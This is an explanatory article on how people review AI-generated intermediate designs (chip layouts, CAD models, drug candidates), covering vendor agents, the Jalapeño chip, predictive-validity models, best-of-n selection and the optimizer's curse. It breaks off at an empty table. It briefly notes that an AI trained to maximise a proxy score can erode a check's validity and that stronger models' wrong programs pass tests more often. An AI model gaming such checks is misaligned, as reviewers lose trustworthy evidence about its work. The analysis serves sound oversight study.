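# Overseeing AI in staged engineering design: judging chip layouts, CAD models and drug candidates before results exist

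## How staged design works and where AI takes part

Staged design means developing a product through a series of partial versions, each more detailed and expensive than the last, and deciding after each one whether to continue. Makers of computer chips, mechanical parts and medicines all work this way because building and testing a finished product for every idea would cost too much. AI systems now produce many of the partial versions, but people still have to approve them, often months or years before anyone can find out whether the finished product works.

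An *intermediate artifact* is a partial product that later stages build on, such as a chip layout that has no wires yet, a computer model of a bracket, or a candidate molecule. A *gate* is the decision point at which someone approves the artifact, sends it back or drops it. (Chip engineers also use "gate" for their smallest logic circuits, which are called "cells" here.) The *outcome* is how the finished design performs in use, or in the most definitive test available. Because the outcome comes late, reviewers use *proxy metrics*, which are quantities that are easy to measure early and stand in for the outcome, such as the estimated length of wire a chip layout will need.

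### The three sequences

A digital chip begins as hardware code, text that describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. Engineers simulate the code and fix what fails. A synthesis tool then translates it into a netlist, which lists the logic cells and the connections between them. Placement gives every cell and memory block a position on the silicon. The next step builds the clock tree, a branching network that carries the timing signal to all the storage elements at nearly the same moment. Routing then draws the metal wires. At sign-off, engineers run final checks that signals arrive in time, that the layout obeys the factory's rules and that it still matches the netlist. They judge the result by its power, performance and area, or PPA. They then release the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Engineers can't measure the real chip until it comes back some months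 later.

The design work alone usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article from a Chinese business outlet, and writing and testing the hardware code can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. Engineers may wait days to learn whether a netlist that looks better after synthesis is still better after placement and routing, and often it is not. Synopsys (2026), which sells design software and so has some interest in the figure being large, puts the cost of designing one advanced AI chip at $500 million to $875 million. It says such designs typically need two or three tape-outs, bringing the total to between $1 billion and $2.5 billion before the first chip ships. If that is right, a layout that has passed every check before tape-out commonly goes through the factory again.

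Mechanical design has fewer steps. The brief sets out the loads a part must carry, the space it must fit, the material and the price. A designer turns the brief into a CAD (computer-aided design) model, a precise three-dimensional description of the shape that other software can measure and modify. Engineers then simulate the part, most often with finite element analysis, which divides the model into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. If the results look acceptable, a workshop makes a prototype for people to test, then the manufacturer pays for tooling and starts production. A simple bracket can go from brief to tested prototype in days or weeks. A car or an aircraft structure takes years, and fatigue cracks may appear only after long service. For a moulded part, ordering the steel mould to be cut is roughly equivalent to tape-out for a chip, because altering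 hardened steel is slow and expensive.

Drugs take longest to develop, commonly ten to fifteen years in all. Researchers first choose a *target*, usually a protein whose activity they believe drives a disease. They screen compounds against it, and a compound that shows activity is a *hit*. Chemists modify hits until they have a *lead*, which is more potent and more selective, and they refine the leads until one molecule becomes the *candidate*. Toxicologists test the candidate in animals. Phase I trials give it to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase II looks for a first sign of benefit in patients, commonly a few hundred at most, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. A regulator then decides on approval. The team picks the target first but gets little direct evidence that acting on it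 helps patients until Phase II, after making most of the other choices that depend on it.

### Meeting the requirements and meeting the need

All three sequences use two kinds of checks, and a design can pass one but fail the other. *Verification* checks that a design meets its written requirements, and *validation* checks that it does what its users need under real conditions.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is an example. Its engineers reused a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4 and met its specification. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number in the unit's software grew too large for the space allotted to it, the unit and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds into the flight sequence. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the specification had left out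 the new rocket's trajectory. A simulated flight along the real trajectory would have exposed the mistake, but checking the unit more carefully against its requirements would not have, because the mistake was in the requirements.

Most early gates are verification checks. A reviewer can compare a netlist with the hardware code it came from, or a CAD model with the dimensions in the brief, on the day the draft arrives. Validation tends to come last because it needs something close to the finished product and its real surroundings.

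### Design agents for chips

Chip engineers work in electronic design automation (EDA) software, and three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, take more than 90 per cent of EDA revenue, according to Huxiu. All three now offer *agents*, which are systems built on language models that plan a task, run the design tools, read the results and revise their own work. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 such systems, summarises the commercial products from the vendors' own materials. A Synopsys agent writes hardware code from a specification, generates tests for it and runs the checking tools in a loop. Cadence's ChipStack does similar work on code, tests and debugging, and a companion product, AgentStack, coordinates agents for physical layout. The Siemens product, Fuse, covers work from chip verification to circuit boards and manufacturing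 sign-off.

Much of this effort goes into writing and verifying hardware code, because these tasks appear to take up most of the engineering time. ChipAgents, a start-up in the same business, estimates that functional verification takes about 60 per cent of that time and writing the code another 25 per cent, according to Huxiu. These are also the stages at which software can check the work soonest.

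Within months, vendors went from describing AI as an assistant to promoting it as autonomous. In February 2026 Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026) described ChipStack as an assistant to engineers. By the Computex trade fair a few months later, Cadence was presenting an extended version as a fully autonomous virtual engineer with "Level-5 autonomy". In July Synopsys (2026) described an agent, built with Nvidia's technology, that breaks a verification goal into parts and directs specialised agents over long runs. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* reports that Siemens claimed the same month to have sped up library characterisation more than tenfold. Library characterisation measures how each standard cell behaves so that other tools can predict timing and power. In September Synopsys announced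 a platform called Autopilot and reported reaching verification closure, the point at which the tests have exercised enough of the design, up to 50 times faster (*Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, company text carried by Design & Reuse). Two days later Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement on GPT-Synopsys. According to Huxiu, they plan to train models to operate Synopsys tools directly and revise designs repeatedly to improve PPA.

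Documented use is more limited. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported at the launch that Autopilot would be generally available by the end of 2026. The chipmaker AMD already uses two workflows that Synopsys developed with Microsoft and opened to other customers for evaluation in July; an autonomous debugging workflow cut cycle time by up to 40 per cent in initial results (Synopsys, 2026). For Cadence, the most specific account comes from the chip designer Tenstorrent. Its engineers tried ChipStack for three months on three important design blocks and cut verification time by up to a factor of four, according to EMSNow's *Cadence Releases ChipStack AI Super Agent*, which reproduces Cadence's release. In February, Siemens opened early access to its Questa One toolkit, which connects general coding agents such as Claude Code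 to its verification software.

Huxiu, drawing on expert interviews, reports that the chipmaker Analog Devices pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year plus usage charges. It also reports that in a typical trial, fewer than ten people share four or five licences and assess the tool for a year or more before the company decides whether to expand.

Engineers at chip companies do use these agents, but what they have gained is harder to say. The performance figures come from vendors, or from customers quoted in a vendor's release, and "up to" marks the best case, not the average. Every figure measures speed or test coverage within a stage, and none measures how a finished chip performed. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, observes that older tools still check the work of all the new agents, whatever each vendor means by "autonomous". That is some comfort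 to a reviewer, since engineers have long experience of what those tools catch. But the tools mostly check a design against its written requirements, so a design can pass every check even if the requirements are wrong.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is one AI-assisted design from this period that has reached silicon, and a fair amount of detail about it is public. OpenAI designed it, and Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable layout. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and credited its own models with speeding up parts of the design and optimisation.

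The nine-month figure depends on where the count starts. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report from the conference where OpenAI's engineers presented the chip, counts from the first hardware code, but the engineers' timeline put the architectural concept in late 2024. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months to a tape-out in November 2025. A custom chip normally takes a year and a half to two years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, which also attributes some of the speed to Broadcom's reuse of much of its existing logic from one customer's chip to the next. The project was fast by either count, but nobody outside it can tell how much of the speed came from AI.

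The clearest accounts of AI's contribution concern small circuits. OpenAI's engineers used an internal model with XLS, a high-level hardware language, and ServeTheHome reports that they measured a 56 per cent gain in power, performance and area (PPA) over a human baseline on one type of multiplier, and a 10 per cent smaller matrix unit. Shan and colleagues report the same 10 per cent reduction and an 8 per cent reduction in the area of the vector-processing circuits, but note that OpenAI did not specify the voltage and temperature conditions behind its claims of better timing and power. According to Huxiu, the team still used the standard tools for sign-off. The conference also revealed that the specification kept changing during the design, with major changes up to the day the team froze the hardware code. AI made late changes easy to produce, but it is less clear that it made them easy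 to review, and verification is harder when the specification changes until the last day.

Measured results arrived in August 2026, nine months after tape-out. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt at peak throughput than the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison, across three public models. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. They caution that the test used single requests of fixed length, which are much easier to tune for than real agents' long, many-turn sessions. The results are good evidence that the chip works but weak evidence about the AI's part in designing it, because nobody taped out a second Jalapeño without AI for comparison.

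Shan and colleagues report that a revision of the August chip, with about 25 per cent better performance per watt, was already in the factory, and they expect production to ramp up gradually over 2027. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that this deployment would begin with a limited number of systems. Performance at scale, under real traffic and over years of wear, will be known only later.

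### CAD models and drug candidates

General-purpose language models are the newest AI tools in mechanical design. They usually write a short program in a language such as OpenSCAD, or in Python with the CadQuery library, and a geometry engine runs it to produce the solid. This approach suits language models because they are best at writing code. It also lets an engineer read the program and change a dimension. Topology optimisation, an older family of methods, starts with a block of material and the expected loads, then removes material that carries little stress. Both approaches produce geometry, which is an early step in the design sequence. A demonstration in which a model turns a sentence into a flange shows only that the model can make a flange-shaped solid. Later stages check whether the part fits its neighbours, survives its loads and comes out of a mould.

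AI is used in drug discovery mostly before the first human trial. Some systems search genetic data and the scientific literature for promising targets. Structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold calculate a protein's shape from its sequence, which helps chemists see where a molecule might bind. Generative models propose new molecules, and other models estimate how strongly each will bind or how toxic it will be, so that chemists make and test fewer of them. A few programmes have gone much further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design the molecule, rentosertib, that acts on it. In 2025 researchers published Phase II results from 71 patients, though a trial of that size provides much less evidence than a Phase III trial would.

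### The decision at the gate

In all three fields, the person who approves a stage, whether an engineer, manager or safety reviewer, must decide from the draft and its proxy metrics before there is evidence about the outcome. Approval commits money to the next stage, which will build on any errors in this one. Some approvals are final in practice, such as approval to manufacture a set of chip masks or to give a trial volunteer a dose.

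Evidence about whether a design works comes only from taking it further, so reviewers can't wait for certainty before approving it. Early approvals are partly a way to get that evidence. It can be sensible to advance a hit that will probably fail, because the next round of tests is cheap and will show whether it does. Approving a chip at tape-out with the same odds would be reckless. According to Huxiu, one design error that reaches the factory means months of delay and a new tape-out costing upwards of $10 million. Suppose an extra week of review costs $200,000. Even if we count only a $10 million loss and ignore the delay, the week pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an error by more than two percentage points.

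The arithmetic is simple, but the overseer rarely knows the two points. Finding them requires comparing earlier judgements with what later happened to the designs. AI shortens drafting but not the wait for that comparison. For Jalapeño, the time from tape-out to published measurements was as long as the whole official design period, and a drug trial still has to run until patients get better or worse. More drafts therefore reach the gate before the results of earlier ones are in.

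## Predictive validity and how successive approvals combine

Approving a draft is a kind of prediction. The reviewer expects designs that score better now, or that seem better to the reviewer, to turn out better later. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of how often that expectation comes true. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, while the tools for finding drugs became much faster. They expect the model to apply wherever good candidates are rare and a series of measurements narrows a large set of possibilities to a small one.

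### Scores, outcomes and thresholds

In the model, every candidate design has a score at the gate, *Y*, and an outcome, *R*. The reviewer approves the design if *Y* reaches a chosen threshold, and the design counts as good if *R* reaches a separate threshold. The true positive rate is the share of good designs that get approved, and the false positive rate is the share of bad designs that get approved. Predictive validity, written ρ, is the correlation between *Y* and *R* across all candidates. At ρ = 1 the scores rank the designs exactly as their outcomes will, and at ρ = 0 choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. Scannell and Bosley count a chemist's gut feeling and the ranking from a management meeting as scores, as well as instrument readings.

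For their main calculations, they assume that *Y* and *R* follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), and they measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. A single gate's behaviour then depends only on the two thresholds and ρ.

The threshold on *Y* determines how strict the gate is and how many drafts the team must produce. If designs must be at least 2.32 standard deviations above average, only the top 1% pass, so the team must produce about 100 drafts for each approval. At 3.09 standard deviations, it must produce about 1,000. AI makes drafts easier to produce, which makes stricter gates practical.

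The threshold on *R* sets how rare good designs are. When about 30 per cent of candidates are good, even a gate with ρ = 0.4 approves mostly good ones if it is strict. When only 0.6 per cent are good, most of what the same gate approves is bad, however strict it is. A gate can therefore seem to get worse without changing. For example, as existing treatments improve, a new drug has to do more to count as a success, so fewer of the drugs that pass the same laboratory test succeed.

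### Reliability and agreement between stages

Two other properties of a score are easier to observe than its validity, and people often mistake them for validity. One is reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives the same answer. Suppose that 9 per cent of the variation in a score comes from the outcome, 86 per cent from some fixed quirk of the method and 5 per cent from chance. Two runs of the method will correlate at 0.95, but the score's correlation with the outcome is only 0.3, the square root of 0.09. Averaging many runs removes the variation due to chance but not the quirk. Much design software returns the same number every time it reads the same file, so it is perfectly reliable whether or not that number predicts the outcome.

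Scannell and Bosley exclude chance error from their definition of validity because larger samples can reduce it. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) adds it back, which makes more sense for a reviewer who can assess a design only once.

Chance error, or noise, can also mislead anyone who judges a gate by the designs it approves. According to *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026), noise lowers the average quality of the selected group if the pass rate stays the same. But if the threshold stays the same, noise also changes how many pass. At a lenient gate that approves more than about 80 per cent of designs, extra noise causes more rejections and can, up to a point, raise the average quality of the approved designs. A rising average is therefore weak evidence of better scoring unless the pass rate has held steady.

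The other property is agreement with the next stage. Teams usually find out within weeks whether the next stage approved what they sent, but they may wait years for the outcome. Scannell and Bosley call the next stage an "imperfect" reference test. They point out that if an early score has almost no correlation with the final outcome, the early stage adds nothing useful, even when the next stage keeps approving its choices.

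An early check's correlation with the next check only loosely constrains its correlation with the final outcome. Suppose a quick simulation of a bracket correlates at 0.9 with a detailed simulation, and the detailed simulation correlates at 0.4 with how long brackets last in service. The quick simulation's correlation with service life could be anything from just below zero to about 0.76. If both simulations use the same wrong load from the design brief, their results will agree, but both will miss cracks that form in service.

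### How approvals multiply

Suppose *G* good designs and *B* bad ones arrive at a gate. The number of good designs that leave is *G* times the true positive rate, and the number of bad designs that leave is *B* times the false positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives the rule for a single gate:

ratio of good to bad after the gate = ratio before the gate × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

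The designs that leave one gate are the ones that arrive at the next, so over a whole sequence these factors multiply.

A process might start with 100 good designs and 10,000 bad ones and pass them through three gates, each with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Each gate then multiplies the ratio of good to bad designs by four. After one gate, 80 good and 2,000 bad designs remain. After two there are 64 good and 400 bad, and after three, 51 good and 80 bad. The ratio has risen 64-fold, from 0.01 to 0.64, but only 39 per cent of the approved designs are good, and the gates have rejected nearly half of the good designs.

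If one of the three gates instead passes 80 per cent of good and bad designs alike, the same 51 good designs get through, but with 320 bad ones, and the share of good designs falls to 14 per cent. The final share is the same whichever gate is useless, but a useless early gate costs more because the later stages then spend money on the extra bad designs.

When most drafts are bad, a reviewer usually improves the approved set more by rejecting more bad designs than by approving more good ones. If one of the working gates halved its false positive rate to 0.1, the final share of good designs would rise from 39 to 56 per cent. Raising that gate's true positive rate to 1.0 instead would only raise the share to 44 per cent.

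The rule is exact only if each gate's rates are measured against the final outcome, not the next stage's verdict, and on the designs that actually reach that gate. A gate's record on unfiltered drafts is a poor guide to its performance on drafts that similar gates have already filtered.

### When gates share their mistakes

In the extreme case, a gate exactly repeats an earlier check. Every design that reaches it has already passed that check, so it passes them all, good and bad. Both of its pass rates are 1, and the ratio of good to bad designs stays the same. In the three-gate example, a repeated check lowers the final share of good designs to 14 per cent, just as a useless gate does. But a team that had tested each check separately on fresh drafts would have recorded pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2 for both checks, and would expect a share of 39 per cent.

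Repeated checks by AI judges can add little when the judges make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used public records of eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers each passed at least six of the eight judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7 per cent of wrong answers and 93.1 per cent of right ones, while a majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4 and 95.5 per cent. The ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer acceptance fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so approval by the majority was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than approval from a single call. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the share of questions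 answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. The number of judges was the same in both cases, so predicting whether extra votes will help requires measuring how much the judges' errors overlap.

Most pairs of gates overlap partly, and the normal model can show the effect. If an early gate with a validity of 0.5 approves the top tenth of drafts, the average outcome of the approved designs is 0.88 standard deviations above that of all drafts. Suppose a later gate also has a validity of 0.5 and a threshold that a tenth of all drafts would meet, and its errors are independent of the early gate's. The average for designs that pass both gates is then about 1.45 standard deviations above that of all drafts, but only a fifth of the designs that pass the early gate also pass the later one.

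Suppose instead that the later gate's scores correlate at 0.8 with the early gate's and at only 0.2 with the outcome. The later gate still rejects more than 40 per cent of the designs that reach it, so it appears selective. Yet the average outcome of the designs that pass both gates falls to about 0.73. This is because the later gate's scores mostly track the errors in the early score, so it tends to keep designs the early gate was wrong to approve and reject those it was right to approve. Scannell and Bosley found the same effect and conclude that a test isn't valid just because its results match those of other tests.

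They also compared one good gate with several mediocre ones. A tenth of the starting candidates are good, and a tenth would meet each gate's threshold. The gates' scores correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the outcome. One gate with a correlation of 0.9 needs about 14 starting candidates for each good design it finds, while two gates at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70. The single gate's approved designs also include the highest share of good ones. Adding gates usually raises that share, but each new gate raises it by less than the last, and every gate discards some good designs.

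### Choosing the best of many drafts

AI-assisted design often uses *best-of-n* selection instead of having a reviewer judge one draft against a threshold. The system produces hundreds of drafts, a scoring tool ranks them and the top one goes forward.

Under the normal model, a design's outcome is ρ times its score plus a remainder that is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score does nothing for the remainder, which averages zero. The winner's expected outcome is therefore

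ρ × (expected highest score among *n* drafts)

with everything in standard deviations. The expected highest score grows very slowly. It is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that is easy to use on a calculator: (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942) raised to the fourth power. The double logarithm is why extra drafts buy so little.

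| Drafts | Winner's expected outcome at ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.6 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

If a score correlates at 0.3 with the outcome, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts gives an expected outcome 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, choosing from 10 drafts gives 1.39. The system would need roughly 300,000 drafts to match that with the weaker score.

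The limit is stricter still if the check gives only a pass or fail. Iyengar derives the chance that a design picked at random from those that pass is good. This chance rises with the number of drafts towards a ceiling, which is the share of good designs among all those the check would pass. More drafts make it more likely that something passes but don't make the passing designs any better. With one good draft per 100 bad ones and a check that passes 80 per cent of good drafts and 20 per cent of bad ones, the ceiling is just under 4 per cent, and ten drafts are enough to reach nine-tenths of it.

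Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B, a small language model, answered each problem in a mathematics set 10,000 times, at least one answer was correct for 98 per cent of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43 per cent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a few fields have a conclusive check, such as a proof assistant for proofs, but most checks score a proxy that a wrong answer can still satisfy. Until a physical design is built, most checks on it are of this second kind.

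### Better judgement against more drafts

In Scannell and Bosley's best-known result, changing the correlation ρ by 0.1 affected the share of good designs among those approved more than changing the number of candidates tenfold, over much of the range they studied. Scannell and colleagues give an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the team screens 10,000 for each one it selects. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the selected candidate is good, from 5 to 10 per cent. To get the same improvement at ρ = 0.4, the team would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates. The best-of-n formula gives a similar result: at 1,000 drafts, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 has about the same effect as multiplying the number of drafts by 22.

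The search for antibacterial drugs offers a suggestive historical case. Around 1930 Gerhard Domagk tested perhaps a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice, and found the first sulfa drug. Decades later GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins, and got five leads and no broad-spectrum candidate worth a clinical trial. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds is more likely to work if chosen by a test whose results correlate 0.8 with how well the drugs work than the best of ten million chosen by a test with a correlation of 0.2. They suspect that compounds that did well against isolated proteins often couldn't get into living bacteria or stay there, whereas a compound that cured a mouse had already done both. But nobody measured either correlation. They acknowledge that the later companies had the harder goal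 of finding drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria, and that the companies' compound collections were poorly suited to the search. Some of the researchers also disclose a commercial stake in better screening methods.

Producing more candidates can still help. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug programmes, gave each programme a budget of 200 molecules to make. Without computer scoring, 7 per cent of programmes succeeded, compared with 73 per cent when a moderately noisy model scored 20 molecules for every one tested. The scores were the true values plus random error, so they had no shared blind spot, and a laboratory tested the molecules the model picked. Scannell and Bosley also found that extra candidates help a great deal when ρ is high and hardly at all when it is low. A design team that can suddenly produce 100 times as many drafts therefore has more reason to spend money on its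 scoring.

The exchange rate also depends on good designs being rare. Scannell and colleagues say their results apply mainly where fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed. This condition fits early drug discovery and probably most raw AI drafts. It fits much less well at a late gate such as tape-out, where engineers have already removed most of the designs that would fail outright.

### The winner's inflated score

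The highest-scoring draft usually turns out worse than its score predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and measured this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the option that comes top has probably had a lucky error.

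The inflation shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first on its true value. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment was 0.22 in the original paper, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. In that case, the option with the highest estimate is still the best one 73 per cent of the time.

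So the choice itself may be sensible, but a naive estimate of what it will deliver comes out too high, as Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*. He notes that the problem has much the same structure as the winner's curse in bidding, where the lowest bidder is likely to be the contractor who most underestimated the cost. In staged design, the overestimate causes problems after the approval. If a layout wins partly because an estimator understated its power use, and the next team plans the cooling around that estimate, that team has less margin than it thinks.

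The inflation is very large with many drafts and a weak score. Suppose the score is an unbiased estimate of the outcome, in the same units, and correlates with it at 0.3. Scores then vary more than three times as widely as outcomes, because most of their variation is error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has an expected score 10.8 outcome standard deviations above the mean and an expected outcome 0.97 above it, so the score overstates the gain about elevenfold.

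The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before using it, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the example above, the right multiplier is ρ², or 0.09. This adjustment changes the forecasts, but it can change which draft wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a rough estimator predicts that layout A will save 10 per cent of power compared with a typical draft, and a careful one predicts 6 per cent for layout B. With multipliers of 0.3 and 0.6, the adjusted savings are 3 and 3.6 per cent, so B is the better choice.

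Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this kind on real data at Meta. They found that it removed more of the bias than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong, but using it still requires some idea of how noisy the estimates are.

### Where the assumptions give way

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, and Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions. Some results were identical, many were similar, and some differed in predictable ways. The assumption matters more for best-of-n selection, because the winner always comes from the extreme end of the scores, where data are scarcest and anomalies accumulate.

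Even a rare scoring fault can make it worse to choose from more drafts. Suppose the scoring software gives one draft in 1,000 an absurdly high score, whatever its quality. The chance that at least one such draft is present is 1 per cent among 10 drafts and 63 per cent among 1,000, and if one is present, it is chosen. At ρ = 0.3, the fault lowers the expected outcome of the top-scoring draft among 1,000 from 0.97 to 0.36, below the 0.46 expected when choosing from 10. The overall correlation between score and outcome, measured on a few hundred ordinary drafts, would probably not reveal the fault.

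Iyengar's data contain a less artificial example. Picking the answer with the highest score from a combination of automated checkers was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time on MATH-500, well above the result from AI judges. On GPQA the same method was right about 43 per cent of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge once. The method's success depends on how accurate the score is among the highest-scoring answers, which can be quite different from its overall accuracy.

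The model also treats ρ as fixed, but ρ depends on both the score and the population of designs being scored. Scannell and colleagues call the range of cases in which a tool predicts well its *domain of validity*, a term from physics. A new generator can produce drafts outside that range or make bad drafts harder to spot. Iyengar compared 17 language models on programming tasks, using the original tests as the gate and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The same original tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o, a far stronger one. If the false positive rate at one gate in the earlier example rose from 0.2 to 0.31, that gate would multiply the ratio by 2.6 instead of 4.

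Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often under 16 of 19 scoring models, but the difference disappeared after he reset the threshold for each model that generated answers. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset, so this fix doesn't apply to them. With either kind of check, a team that upgrades its drafting AI should measure the check's validity again. Validity can fall further if the AI is trained to maximize the score.

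A single scale of quality is another simplification. A chip has to meet targets for power, performance and area together, and a drug has to be both effective and safe. Combining these requirements into one *R* hides which of them a score predicts. Extra gates often help most when they check different requirements, because their errors then overlap little. Classifying designs only as good or bad also treats all bad designs as equal. A false approval that wastes a week of simulation raises the false positive rate as much as one that injures a trial volunteer, so a reviewer has to weigh the consequences separately.

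The most serious difficulty is that hardly anyone knows these numbers. By Scannell and Bosley's count, two gates and an outcome require six parameters (three thresholds and three correlations). Three gates and an outcome require ten. Outcomes exist only for approved designs, which distorts any estimate made from them. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* notes that in diseases with few effective drugs, there may be almost nothing to test a method against.

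Even with unbiased data, small differences in validity are hard to detect. Telling a score with ρ = 0.4 from one with ρ = 0.5 takes about 1,000 designs with known outcomes per score, assuming a separate set of designs for each and the usual statistical standards. No chip company has that many tape-outs to learn from. So most organisations couldn't detect an improvement of this size, which Scannell and Bosley found to be worth as much as a tenfold increase in candidates.

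Scannell and colleagues recommend that experts at least give a number and a range instead of a mark out of five, for instance a correlation of 0.7 that they are fairly sure lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A range is also easy to carry through the compounding rule. In the three-gate example, if reviewers know that the true positive rate is 0.8 but know the false positive rate only to within a factor of two, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 at every gate. The share of good designs among those finally approved could then be anywhere from 7 to 84 per cent.

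## Chip layout: when a convenient measure does not predict the finished chip

Chip placement offers some of the best evidence on how well an early score predicts a later result, because researchers can take hundreds of layouts through all the remaining steps, which nobody can do with hundreds of drug candidates. Software can estimate in seconds how much wire a layout will need. Finishing the layout and calculating how fast the circuit could run takes only hours, so researchers can compare how the layouts rank on estimated wire length and on calculated speed.

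In placement, engineers or software first position the *macros*, which are large ready-made blocks, mostly memories. Software then packs the much smaller standard cells around them. Most AI research on placement concerns macros, because a design has at most a few hundred of them and their positions constrain every later step.

### Wirelength and slack

The usual early score is *half-perimeter wirelength*, or HPWL. A *net* is a group of pins that the wiring must connect. For each net, the software draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the pins, and adds its width to its height. HPWL is the total over all nets:

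HPWL = sum over all nets of [(largest *x* − smallest *x*) + (largest *y* − smallest *y*)]

Suppose a net has three pins, at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 5). The rectangle around them is 4 wide and 5 high, so the net adds 9 to the total. Chip wires run only horizontally and vertically, and the shortest wiring, which branches at (2, 1), is also 9 units long. With more pins, the estimate can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a unit square add 2 to the total, but connecting them takes 3 units of wire.

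Whether a chip can run at its intended speed depends on *slack*, the time to spare when a signal reaches the storage element at the end of its path. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds and a signal takes 1,080, the signal arrives too late and its slack is −80 picoseconds. *Worst negative slack* is the most negative value in the circuit, and *total negative slack* is the sum of the negative values. If three paths have slacks of 200, −30 and −80 picoseconds, the worst negative slack is −80 and the total is −110.

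A layout with less wire can still have more signals that arrive too late. HPWL adds up the estimated lengths of all the wires, but the clock speed depends on the slowest path. A wire's delay grows roughly with the square of its length, because both its resistance and the charge needed to switch it increase with length. Suppose layout A has four wires of length 2 and one of length 10, while layout B has five of length 4. A uses 18 units of wire and B uses 20, but A's longest wire has about six times the delay of any wire in B.

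Engineers shorten these delays by splitting long wires with *buffers*, small amplifying cells. Buffers need room, and a layout packed tightly to save wire may have none where they are needed. Tight packing also crowds the wiring, so the router sends some connections on detours that HPWL does not count. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good macro placement also depends on power delivery and electrical characteristics.

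### Six AI placers in the full design flow

By 2024 researchers were training and comparing most AI placers on wirelength. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the placers that scored best on wirelength also produced better chips. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 open circuits, ranging from a few hundred cells to more than 850,000. They ran the output of six placers through OpenROAD, a free set of tools that turns hardware code into a fully routed layout. They class all six as AI-based, although one uses simulated annealing, a 1980s search method that makes random changes, keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

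The table gives their results for macro placement as ratios to those of OpenROAD's own placer. Lower is better in every column.

| Placer | HPWL between macros | Final wirelength | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
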